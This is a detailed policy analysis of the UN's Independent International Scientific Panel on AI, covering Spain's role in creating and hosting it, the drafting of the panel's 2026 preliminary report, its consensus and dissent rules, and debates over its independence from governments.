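The Assembly adopted their text without a vote, although the United States was already suspicious of UN work on AI. This was a considerable achievement, but the agreement lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the United States called a vote on the panel's members and described the panel as an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Digital Watch reported. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but was worried about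 a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) overstates Spain's claim by calling the resolution from Spain and Costa Rica the first consensus resolution on global AI governance. The Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024, one proposed by the United States in March and one by China in July. Those resolutions set out principles and promises of cooperation. It is more accurate to say that the resolution from Spain and Costa Rica was the first to create permanent institutions.

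Spain's government also wanted to promote its own model of AI while helping to run the negotiations, and those aims are hard to reconcile. In May 2025, while Gómez was still running the negotiations, the cabinet approved the €3 million for the UN. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service said in *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025) that the money would help move "the Spanish model of artificial intelligence to the center of international negotiations". A co-facilitator should not be promoting a national model. There is no sign that Gómez did so, and the resolution does not provide for the common rules that Sánchez wants.

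The ministry also counts Carme Artigas as part of Spain's record. She and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. She was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when Guterres appointed her in October 2023, but she left the government at the end of that year, and the advisory body did most of its work in 2024. Its members served in a personal capacity, so the credit for its proposals belongs more to Artigas than to the Spanish state.

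### Rules in Europe and at home

Artigas did negotiate the EU's AI Act for the Spanish government. The presidency of the EU's Council, where the member governments meet, rotates every six months, and the country holding it negotiates with the European Parliament on behalf of all of them. Spain held it from July to December 2023. France, Germany and Italy were then resisting binding rules for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and the June 2024 European elections were approaching. The Council and Parliament reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. It put some obligations on all general-purpose models and stricter ones on the most powerful.

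A failure that week could have delayed the law by a year or more, so Spain deserves a good deal of credit. It shares that credit, because EU governments had settled their common position a year earlier under the Czech presidency and formally adopted the law in May 2024 under Belgium's. Sánchez was therefore slightly wrong when he said in Madrid that the EU adopted the Act during Spain's presidency. In April 2026, López said that EU governments wanted to amend the Act, at Spain's request, to ban systems that create sexual deepfakes.

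Spain also moved early on enforcement. Its AI supervision agency, AESIA, started work in June 2024, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The AI Act gave member states until August 2025 to name their authorities. AESIA's main task is to supervise "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Sánchez calls it the first agency of its kind in Europe.

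The national law has been much slower. At an event on 28 May 2026, López listed a law on the good use and governance of AI among Spain's measures, according to La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026). But the cabinet had approved the bill only that week, almost two years after AESIA opened, and it still had to pass parliament, where Sánchez's coalition had no majority of its own.

Sánchez presented his IA360 plan on 21 September. It sets out measures for the next 12 months, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026). Euronews reported that these include more supervision, aid for small firms and changes in education. Sánchez also promised to meet unions and employers in October to draw up a "new social contract for AI", intended to protect people as AI changes their work. The day after presenting the plan, he was one of several leaders who spoke in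 New York at a forum on protecting children from AI, convened by France's president, Emmanuel Macron.

### Technology

Sánchez told the New Delhi summit that Spain wanted to be at the forefront of AI, and to shape the technology as well as use it. He said that Spain ranked sixth in the world in AI "adoption and competitiveness", without naming a source. Microsoft also ranked Spain sixth in late 2025, by the share of working-age people who use generative AI (about 42%). If that was his source, the ranking measures only adoption. Most of those people were presumably using American products, which fits Sánchez's complaint about dependence better than his claim to be at the forefront.

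The state's main attempt to build its own AI is ALIA, a family of open language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center provides the computing power, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). Sánchez put the initial investment at €10.1 million when he launched the models in January 2025, El Periódico de Ceuta reported. OpenAI raised more than 3,000 times as much in a single funding round that year, though the comparison is a little unfair because ALIA could use a supercomputer that Spain and the EU had already paid for. ALIA also has a narrower purpose, which is to handle languages such as Basque and Galician well. The government planned to try the models first in the tax agency and in primary health care.

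At the same launch, Sánchez said that the "why" and "what for" of AI mattered more than the "how", according to La Moncloa (2025). This is a sensible position for a country that cannot compete on scale, and it is more modest than what he said in New Delhi a year later.

Spain's other plans are mostly about hardware. In New Delhi Sánchez pointed to a bid led by the telecoms company Telefónica for one of the EU's "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. In September López announced another €267 million to equip a centre in Málaga for IMEC, a Belgian chip research institute, as El Español's *Pedro Sánchez busca impulsar un nuevo contrato social para la IA* (2026) noted.

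Spain's 2024 national AI strategy added €1.5 billion to the €600 million the government had already committed, according to CASADOMO (2024). Most of this came from Spain's recovery plan, which the EU finances. The EU set August 2026 as the final deadline for completing projects under its recovery fund, so Spain will have to fund more of any successor strategy itself.

### Three million euros and a laboratory in Valencia

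The ministry described the €3 million as the most ambitious contribution any country had made to the UN's work on AI governance. The sum is 0.2% of the new money in Spain's own AI strategy, so if the ministry is right, other governments have given very little. The money pays for a branch of Amandeep Singh Gill's office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The branch is in Quart de Poblet, just outside Valencia, at a site the UN already used. The government also presented the branch as part of the region's recovery from the floods of October 2024, which killed more than 200 people.

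This branch became the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which the UN launched on 28 May 2026, five weeks after the panel met in Madrid. Its director is Ana García Robles, a Spanish telecommunications engineer who previously led a European association for the data industry. The lab opened with two days of workshops, for about 60 people, on how to make different countries' AI rules work together and how companies apply such rules in practice.

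UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) promised two papers for the Global Dialogue's July session in Geneva. One would map the world's AI rules for governments and set out options for cooperation, and the other would describe what companies do. The panel is not allowed to offer policy options, so the lab could fill a gap. But the UN said the papers would carry the views of the contributing experts, not necessarily its own.

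The Spanish government expects much more than a small office with one launch event and two promised papers. La Moncloa described the lab as a global coordinating body whose reports would feed into the General Assembly's decisions, and in April it predicted that the lab would be an "indispensable producer of knowledge". The lab may also have little time. The ministry said in May 2025 that the branch would do its work over the next two years, and the lab opened after one of those years had passed.

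### Critics at home

Spanish critics have mostly attacked Sánchez's motives and his government's delivery. In September, the conservative press complained that AI was a refuge from his domestic troubles. On delivery, José A. González (2025) reported in *The Government Unveils ALIA, Its AI That Warns 'It Is Not Safe'* that the government's AI arrived several months late and did not recognise Sánchez. The second fault is trivial in a first release, but the delay is a fair criticism, and the AI bill has been slow too.

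The government does not seem to have answered these critics directly. Its general defence is that regulation protects people. López said in April that it would be worth it if Spain could stop Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from "undressing" a 13-year-old girl in a fake image, or stop a fraudster from using stolen data against an elderly person. This is a good argument for rules, but it does not show that Spain leads other countries or that its plans arrive on time.

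In October the government's International Advisory Council on AI backed regulation, according to Público's *Expertos internacionales respaldan la regulación de la IA frente a los tecno-oligarcas* (2026). López's ministry set up the council in 2024 as its own adviser, so the council's support carries limited weight as an outside judgement.

### Other countries that convene

India is the clearest example of convening on a larger scale. Its AI Impact Summit in February 2026 drew representatives of more than 100 countries and was the largest AI summit so far, according to Eduardo González's *Sánchez calls in New Delhi for "an inclusive global framework"* (2026). About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, though the text was voluntary and fairly general. At the June briefing, India's delegate cited the summit while asking the panel to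 give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks.

Switzerland has a more lasting advantage, because Geneva already houses much of the UN. In July 2026 the city hosted the first full session of the Global Dialogue, attended by the governments that were supposed to use the evidence from the panel that met in Madrid. In 2027 Geneva is due to host the successor to India's summit.

In July 2025 China proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. It also works through the UN, where in June its delegate warned the General Assembly against an "AI iron curtain" and asked for more sharing of knowledge and open-source technology. This appeals to many developing countries, and China has models to share, while Spain has few.

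In November 2023, at Bletchley Park, Britain held the first summit in the series that India continued. Governments there commissioned the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Ressa told the Assembly in June that the panel had relied on the report, so the British summit has already shaped the panel's evidence. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. Spain is not a G20 member but attends as a permanent guest.

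Spain has distinguished itself by working through the UN, where every country has a seat, and by giving some money as well as making speeches. But Costa Rica did just as much to negotiate the resolution, with far fewer resources. Spain is also not central to what followed, since El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Global Dialogue's first session.

### What hosting gained Spain

The Spanish government wanted its "model" of AI to have more influence abroad. The Madrid meeting could do little to help, since the panel is not allowed to recommend anyone's policies. A host could reasonably expect attention, contacts and goodwill.

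Spain did little to make use of the goodwill at the briefing on 19 June. Bengio praised the Madrid retreat at length, but neither co-chair thanked the Spanish government. The only mention of Spain in the United Nations transcript comes from Costa Rica's delegate, who recalled that the two countries had co-facilitated the resolution. Seven other EU members, including Estonia and Luxembourg, made their own statements in addition to the EU's joint one. The transcript contains no statement from Spain. It may have gaps, but the chair introduced each speaker by country and never called on Spain.

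Spain may have stayed quiet to avoid seeming to claim influence over the panel, or because it was content with the EU's statement. Either way, it passed up an easy opportunity, since a national statement takes three minutes and Bengio had just asked governments to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid.

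## The work plan for the first report

When the panel met in Madrid on 22 April 2026, it had ten weeks left to publish a report, which the UN wanted before the Global Dialogue's session in Geneva on 6–7 July. The members had already divided into seven working groups. In Madrid they discussed the report's scope and structure and proposed a small editorial group to coordinate the working groups. They seem to have done most of the writing in the following weeks.

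The schedule was tight mainly because the UN and its member states took more than half the available time to appoint the panel. Resolution 79/325 came 314 days before the Geneva session, and 170 of those days had passed when the members' terms began on 12 February. At their first online meeting, on 3 March, Guterres told the members they were "in a race against time".

### Why the report was preliminary

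The panel's job is to write scientific assessments, which the United Nations describes as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". An assessment collects the studies on a question, judges how good they are, and sets out what the evidence supports and where the studies conflict. This is quicker than doing new research, but still slow. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes five to seven years to produce each full assessment and uses hundreds of authors. The AI panel had 40 members, most with full-time jobs elsewhere, and less than five months.

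An assessment also can't be more up to date than the research behind it. Bengio and Ressa launched the report on 1 July at a press conference recorded by UN Transcripts. Bengio said that labour studies of AI's effect on jobs, for example, take a year or two, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Ressa said the report's figures ran through May, which already felt "like a while ago".

The members had a head start on some subjects because Bengio's International AI Safety Report had already brought together research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. That report has much less on farming, schools or culture, so the panel had more of its own work to do there. Bengio had also handled a short deadline in this way before, publishing an interim version of the report in May 2024, eight months before the first full edition.

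He told the General Assembly on 19 June that it was clear "from the beginning" that the panel's first report could not be exhaustive. The members chose a preliminary assessment so that what they published would be rigorous. This was sensible, because a full report would probably have missed the Geneva session, and a hurried survey of every subject could have damaged the panel's reputation at the start.

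But a shorter report gives more power to whoever decides what to leave out. The report focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and governments had no formal part in choosing them. Pakistan's delegate said on 19 June that early clarity about the report's scope would help member states prepare. The panel published the report 12 days later, which left governments five days to read it before the Geneva meeting.

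It is less clear when the members made this choice. *Protecting children in the age of AI*, an interview with panel member Sonia Livingstone published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, already referred to an "initial report" due in July. The page is undated, but Valverde (2026) used the same quotations from Livingstone in *Early AI Use Risks Children’s Development, Safety* on 1 April, three weeks before the Madrid meeting. However, "initial" may have meant only "first". IE University was no clearer after the meeting, calling the July document a "first output" in one article and a "first report" in the other.

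The briefing on 19 June seems to be the first time anyone clearly called the report "preliminary" in public. Most likely the members knew by March that they could not write a full report, and worked out in Madrid how much they could manage. Nobody has published minutes that would confirm this.

The UN was slow to update its wording. On 27 June, its FAQ still described the report due in Geneva as an "inaugural annual report". It is still somewhat unclear whether the July document counts as an annual report. Bengio calls the report due in 2027 the panel's first annual report, and a press release from the United Nations (2026) calls it the "first comprehensive report". The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* calls it the "next annual report", which suggests that the preliminary report was also an annual report.

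Going by Bengio's wording, the panel missed its first annual report. Governments do not seem to mind much. On 19 June, India's delegate asked the panel to stick strictly to its mandate but did not object to a preliminary report.

### Seven working groups

The panel as a whole chose seven themes that it thought mattered most for policy, and formed a working group on each:

1. **AI science, advances and trajectories:** what AI systems can do and where the trends may lead.
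2. **Societal applications:** the use of AI in science, health, education and agriculture.
3. **Economic implications:** jobs, productivity and development.
4. **Security, systems and environmental implications.**
5. **Human rights, information and democracy.**
6. **Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety.**
7. **Management, governance and reliability:** Bengio's name for this group also included "capacity building", which means helping countries acquire the skills and institutions to deal with AI.

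According to the UNRIC interview, the panel had already "divided itself into seven working groups" before the Madrid meeting, so the members must have done this within about four weeks of their first online meeting.

Almost everything known about how the groups worked comes from the UN transcript of Bengio's account on 19 June. Members chose groups by ranking them according to how much they thought they could contribute. If each member joined only one, the groups had five or six people on average. The panel does not seem to have published a list of each group's members.

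A volunteer facilitator in each group kept it on schedule, made sure drafts circulated, and raised problems at a weekly online meeting of the whole panel. Facilitators had no extra say in the discussions, and another member often spoke for the group at the weekly meeting. This made it harder for the seven facilitators to end up running the panel just because they had taken on the administrative work.

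The members also agreed unanimously that any member could read another group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow how it reached its decisions. Bengio said this was meant to prevent groups from working in isolation or duplicating work.

Few members can have used this right often. Towards the end, following everything would have meant nine meetings a week: seven for the working groups, one for the plenary and one for the editorial group. Bengio said most members had two or three. A computer scientist could check the economics chapter, but most members probably relied on the plenary and the shared drafts to learn what other groups were doing.

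There is one glimpse of members learning from each other. At the launch, Ressa said that Leslie Teo, the economist from Singapore, had gone through much of the economic material with other members, and that she had learned a lot from it. (The automatic transcript calls him "Leslie Cho".)

### What the members added in Madrid

In Madrid, the members planned the report and the editorial group. They also discussed what would happen if one of them rejected a finding, which led to a rule for signing off on the final text.

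Just before the meeting, the report's contents were still undecided. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, a reprint of the interview with Mennatallah El-Assady, described her concerns as topics that "could be included". One was AI that works in more languages and cultures, which the published report covers in a section on how unevenly AI serves different regions and languages. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had given languages significant attention.

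The editorial group had at least one volunteer from each working group, so at least seven members. It made editorial decisions that could not wait, passed information between the working groups, and looked for tasks that nobody had taken on. It met weekly, and any panel member could attend.

This group of volunteers probably had more influence than the facilitators. Which paragraphs are cut and how a summary is worded affect what readers take from a report, and most members see decisions that cannot wait for the plenary only after they are made. The other members could object in the open meetings and at the final sign-off. Bengio did not name the volunteers, give an example of a decision they made, or say whether the plenary ever reversed one.

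Ressa's remarks help to date the writing. On 19 June she told the Assembly that the panel had "roughly a month to argue this all out", and at the launch she said that the members wrote the report in "about a month and a half". Bengio spoke of the sign-off in the past tense on 19 June, so the text was finished by then. Six or seven weeks before mid-June is late April or early May, just after Madrid. If the members finished in early June, they began at the meeting or immediately after it.

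| Date (2026) | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Members' terms begin |
| 3 March | First online meeting; members elect the co-chairs |
| By 1 April | Seven working groups exist |
| 22 April | Madrid meeting opens |
| Late April to early or mid-June (inferred) | Members write and argue over the text |
| By 19 June | Members have signed off the report |
| 1 July | Panel publishes the preliminary report |
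| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |

The panel seems to have written little of the final text in the seven weeks between its first online meeting and the Madrid meeting. The members spent part of that time forming the groups, and they may also have been reading and collecting studies, which Ressa would not necessarily have counted as writing.

### The report's four parts

Bengio told the Assembly that the report would have four parts, and the published version follows that structure (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The page counts below are for the English edition and exclude the executive summary and references.

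| Part | Contents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why this moment? | What AI is, how it differs from earlier technologies, and why governments need an independent assessment | 3 |
| 2. What does the evidence show? | Eight findings on subjects such as concentration, AI agents and human rights | 13 |
| 3. Findings by domain | One section for each working group | 18 |
| 4. Gaps and next steps | Missing evidence, the limits of the mandate, and future work | 2 |

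Bengio said that all the members contributed to this structure and thought it the best way to meet their mandate by the deadline. Ressa said they had organised the report around "the questions the world is actually asking" instead of academic convention.

That description fits the second part, where most headings are plain statements, such as "Only a handful of actors have trained frontier artificial intelligence models". The third and longest part is organised by working group, with about two and a half pages for each. This was practical for a report written in a hurry, because each group could write its section without waiting for the others.

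The second part must have been harder to write. Its section on AI agents, for example, draws on technical research, security and governance, which belonged to three different groups. The editorial group was well placed to assemble the section because it had a member from each, but Bengio did not say who drafted it.

### Child safety, from working group to published text

Child safety shows how much of this process is still not public. From the start, the sixth group had the subject in its title, but Livingstone, who has spent years studying children's lives online, was in the fifth, on human rights, information and democracy. She told UNRIC that she wanted to bring her knowledge of children's rights to that group.

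No drafts from either group are public, so readers cannot tell who wrote what or whether the two groups disagreed. At the launch, Ressa mentioned a "big discussion" in which the panel considered a separate thematic brief on children. She did not say whether it took place in a working group, in the plenary or in Madrid. There is no public information about what the editorial group did with the subject.

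The published report covers children's rights with human rights in a section of its second part, and child safety in the sixth group's section of its third part. This overlap suggests that open drafts did not remove the split between the groups. There may have been good reason to cover the subject twice, though, since a law that protects children's rights and a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager are different problems. Ressa also told the Assembly that human rights ran through all the sections, so some repetition was deliberate.

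The executive summary, the most widely read part of the report, includes some of Livingstone's concerns. She had called AI-generated sexual abuse material probably one of the most shocking and visible harms, and the summary gives it as its first example of the risks. She may not have been the one who put it there, since Ressa said several members work on child safety and human rights. The summary does not mention another of Livingstone's concerns, that AI companies take children's data without consent.

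She also wanted the panel to consult children around the world, but the timetable made that very difficult. On 19 June, Bengio still described a way to consult people outside the panel as something it might set up later. The same day, Ressa listed child safety among the thematic briefs the members had discussed. A brief on that subject would give them another chance to consult children.

### The co-chairs' verdict

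Bengio called the Madrid meeting an "unequivocal success". He said that it came when the members needed to agree quickly, and that the working relationships they formed there shaped the drafting.

Ressa described a rougher process, with "moments of hair-tearing frustration", and said that bringing together 40 brilliant people makes their disagreements "more precise". The debate covered both risks and opportunities, with members from developing countries pressing for the opportunities. She was describing the whole process and did not mention Madrid in her opening statement.

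Both co-chairs had reasons to present the work favourably. They were about to publish a report under their own names, and Bengio was asking governments to pay for more in-person meetings. The dates partly support him, because the writing seems to have started soon after the meeting. But with a deadline on 1 July, the members would have had to start about then anyway. They had formed seven working groups without meeting in person, so they could probably have formed an eighth the same way.

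Other members could settle some of this, but none seems to have published an account of the closed sessions. Livingstone and El-Assady gave their interviews before Madrid, and there appears to be nothing from Román Orús, the Spanish member, or the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Their silence is not evidence for or against Bengio's verdict. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits who may see its documents, so a member who thought the two days were badly spent would have had little freedom to say so.

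## Consensus and dissent among forty experts

In Madrid, the panel's members asked what would happen if one of them rejected a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They had no rule for settling such a dispute. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that Resolution 79/325 left the panel's procedures open because governments could not agree on them.

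### The sign-off rule

Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June how the panel handled disagreement, according to the United Nations transcript. At the end of the writing period, each member had time to read the whole text and give it a "go" or "no-go". If a member disagreed, the panel would say so at the end of the report and publish anyway, so that "no one can actually veto what the majority of the panel members think". Nobody used this option to record dissent. Bengio said the members negotiated instead, and that the option remains open for later reports.

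He did not say how large the majority must be. A bare majority of 40 is 21, but he also spoke of a "sufficient majority", which could mean more. He did not explain whether a dissenting note would give the member's name and reasons, or whether a member could approve the report and still object to one sentence in it.

That last gap makes the lack of dissent hard to interpret. If members can only accept or refuse the whole report, a member who dislikes one sentence in its 59 pages has to refuse all of it or let the sentence stand. Most people would let it stand after weeks of meetings and with the launch date fixed.

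The rule also gives a determined member some bargaining power, though not a veto. A report approved by all 40 members carries more weight than one with a dissent at the end, so the majority has a reason to soften a sentence if a member threatens to dissent.

### What "consensus" means here

Unanimity means all 40 members accept a statement. A majority view needs only 21 and can leave 19 opposed. Broad consensus has no fixed threshold, but it means nearly all members accept the statement and the rest can tolerate it. Recorded dissent is a published note that a member disagrees, and it can accompany a majority view or a broad consensus.

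In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claimed "a broad consensus among its members" but added that it expected no member to endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".

The co-chairs have described the agreement differently. Bengio told the Assembly about majority rule with recorded dissent. At the launch on 1 July, according to UN Transcripts, Ressa called the report's contents "the minimum we all agree on", which implies unanimity. The most likely explanation is that the members looked for wording everyone could tolerate and kept majority rule as a fallback they never needed.

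### Thirty-nine against one

The executive summary contains the sentence "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." Suppose that 39 members accept it and one does not, because he or she thinks that testing, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down are reliable enough. (There is no sign that any member took this view.)

If the panel required unanimity on every line, roughly as governments do when they approve the IPCC's climate summaries, the sentence could not appear as written. The members would have to cut it or weaken it until all 40 agreed, perhaps to "Methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems need further research." Readers would not know that 39 experts wanted a stronger statement.

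Under the panel's rule, the original sentence stays, and a note at the end records that one member rejects it, but only if that member insists on a note. Otherwise, readers see the sentence and the general disclaimer, which covers the whole report, so they can't tell that anyone rejected this particular sentence. If the other members give way in negotiation, readers get the mild version, as they would under unanimity.

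*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a white paper from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommended a two-thirds vote by governments on the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report by consensus and include every credible position on an issue. A council of 40 member states would then approve it and could change the experts' wording by a two-thirds majority. Any single state could add a footnote of dissent.

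One dissenting expert would therefore never be outvoted 39 to 1. If the other experts found the objection credible, they would set it out in the text beside the main view. The council would then need a two-thirds majority, or 27 of 40 votes, to accept the sentence. If 39 governments accepted it and one did not, the sentence would stand and that government could add a footnote. Readers would see more disagreement than under either of the other rules, but a government's footnote may reflect its interests more than the evidence.

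The choice of rule matters more when the minority is larger. Suppose 24 accept the sentence and 16 do not. If a majority of the panel means 21, the panel's rule would keep the sentence and record up to 16 members against it. In the Oxford council, 16 governments could not rewrite the sentence, because they would need 27 votes. But if they also refused to approve the report, the other 24 would be three votes short of passing it. Morse and colleagues make the experts' text the "default for adoption", which may be meant to resolve such a deadlock, though they still require the council's approval.

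They chose a vote because an annual report leaves less time for negotiation than the IPCC's cycle of several years, and they thought governments would pay more attention to a report those governments had approved. The General Assembly did not take up the idea, and four months later it created a single body of experts with no council of states above it.

### "The floor of our concern, not the ceiling"

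Ressa told the Assembly that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

But the floor of the panel's views can be lower than the centre. Suppose the panel asked its 40 members how likely AI agents are to cause a particular disaster within ten years, and ten said 2%, twenty said 10% and ten said 30%. All 40 could accept "at least 2%", which is the floor. Only thirty could accept "at least 10%", the central estimate, and if the panel published that figure, the other ten would think the report exaggerated the danger. Ressa's claim holds only if the panel wrote statements that all 40 accept, and the disclaimer suggests that it did not always do so.

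She could still be right about the general direction. Evidence of a new danger tends to arrive late, so a rule that requires strong evidence will leave out the early signs. The IPCC's 2007 report, for example, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it excluded any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica because the published research gave no good basis for a number. The 2013 report, which allowed for faster ice loss, gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. AI changes much faster than ice sheets, and the United Nations University (2025) argues that it needs quicker reporting than traditional scientific panels have developed.

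The co-chairs also go further than the agreed text. In a joint message released with the report, they wrote of "risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated" and said that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The executive summary states more cautiously that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". So at least two members are more worried than the text they signed suggests. But both were well known for their warnings about technology before they joined, and their message doesn't show what the other 38 think.

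Consensus did not keep catastrophic risk out of the report. The agreed text warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel gave catastrophic risk too much prominence and gave much less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems already cause.

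The word "may" probably helped members agree on the sentence. A member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign it, but a minister who reads it can't tell which of them is closer to the panel's view. Consensus here makes the statement less precise, which is a different problem from understating the risk. The IPCC reduces this imprecision by giving its words fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to adopt calibrated language of this kind.

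### The same problem with benefits

Consensus can hold down estimates of AI's benefits in the same way. If all 40 members had to agree on how much AI will raise harvests or wages, they could promise no more than the most sceptical member believed. Ressa said at the launch that economists' forecasts of AI's effects "span an order of magnitude", meaning that the highest are about ten times the lowest. The executive summary's statement that economic gains "are not automatic" is safe given such a wide range of forecasts.

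The evidence is also thinnest where the benefits might matter most, because economic studies, as the panel notes, tend to focus on advanced economies, large firms and formal work. A member who believes AI could greatly help small farmers or street traders has few studies to show a doubtful colleague. Morocco's delegate, like India's, wanted more than a list of risks and asked the panel to tell governments what AI does for development. The summary calls the potential benefits "enormous", but that is as vague as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

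In a passage on jobs, the panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the studies could also have measured different things, or something other than AI could have reduced employment among young Americans. The consensus text does not show whether the panel's members disagreed about the reason.

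A private survey would be the most direct test of Ressa's claim. Before negotiations, each member could write down how strongly they would state each main finding. If nearly all of them put the dangers more strongly than the published text does, she is right. The survey might also show that they put the benefits more strongly, since consensus can understate both. Successive drafts would show which sentences the members changed and in which direction. Over several annual reports, later evidence could also show whether the panel mostly errs in the same direction. Without a published survey or drafts, Ressa's claim rests on her impression, though unlike her critics, she attended the discussions.

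### What the EU and the UK asked

On 19 June, before governments had seen the report, the EU's delegate asked how the panel "adjudicates" genuine scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them. Bengio answered the second question by describing the sign-off rule, under which any dissent would appear at the end of the report. On how the members decide who is right, he said only that they listen to each other, seek consensus and sometimes agree to disagree.

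Neither co-chair gave an example of a dispute. Ressa said members from different countries had found it "remarkably easy" to agree on the overwhelming majority of issues, but she did not name the remaining issues.

About an hour after Bengio's reply, the UK's delegate raised disagreement again and asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how panel members and outsiders had shared the drafting. Ressa answered in general terms. She said the drafting was collective, any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a formulation, and "that dissent stays visible". She presumably meant visible to the other members, since by Bengio's account there was no dissent to publish. Neither co-chair said whether the panel would publish its methodology or what outsiders had written. The chair had invited written questions and the EU had promised to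 send a list, so governments may have received fuller answers privately.

Britain had already done what it was asking for, by publishing the principles and procedures for writing Bengio's International AI Safety Report. These require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and they allow dissenting views to be noted, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Bengio had therefore worked under written rules much like the ones he described to the Assembly.

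The panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues argue that it instead produced a "smoothed broad consensus", and they ask it to publish its threshold for consensus and its method for handling minority positions. Dignum, a co-author, supported the idea of the panel and served on the UN advisory body that proposed it. The panel could easily supply much of what they ask for by printing Bengio's brief explanation of the sign-off rule to the Assembly beside its disclaimer and adding the size of the majority.

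## Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the panel was independent of "any company, government, or institution, even the UN itself", according to the United Nations transcript. But the panel depends on governments, which appointed its members and can decide not to continue it; on companies, which employ some members; and on the UN, whose officials run its secretariat. At the same briefing, Ressa said members had felt the influence of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field" but had resisted it.

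### How much say governments should have

During the negotiations, the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked for a panel built like the IPCC. Iraq presented the plan in February 2025 in the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau to steer the work, and independent scientists would write the assessments. In March, the G77 defended this structure as a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

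There is a good case for giving governments a say through a plenary. Most countries have few AI researchers and no large AI company, so people elsewhere decide which questions get studied. In June 2026, for example, Nepal asked the panel how AI's computing infrastructure could move to renewable energy. A plenary would have given Nepal a say in whether the panel took up that question. Governments may also find it harder to ignore a report they helped to plan.

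Developed countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", according to a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc. The IPCC's recent history supports their position. Its member governments failed at four meetings to agree when to publish its next three main reports, reports Carbon Brief, a climate news site. Such delays would be unworkable for a panel that has to report every year. Some governments also use AI to watch their own citizens, and a plenary would give them a say in what the panel studies.

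The text changed a great deal between March and August 2025:

| Version (2025) | Who chooses the experts | What governments can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the General Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee | The advisory committee contributes to the reports |
| First revision, May | A committee of 20: governments elect ten and the Secretary-General appoints ten | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the panel input |
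| Second revision, June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | One exchange of views a year |
| Resolution, August | As in June, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Up to two exchanges of views a year |

The May version came closest to what the G77 wanted. Its plenary would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE. The June draft dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported that the G77 could not support that draft. Global Partners Digital disliked it too, but for nearly the opposite reason. It thought the new way of choosing members gave states too much control.

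The G77 joined the consensus in August but repeated its wish for "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and a strong intergovernmental framework. Both camps sounded fairly content when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The G77 (2026) acknowledged Guterres's efforts to represent all regions. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, called the panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy", according to the UN's account of the debate.

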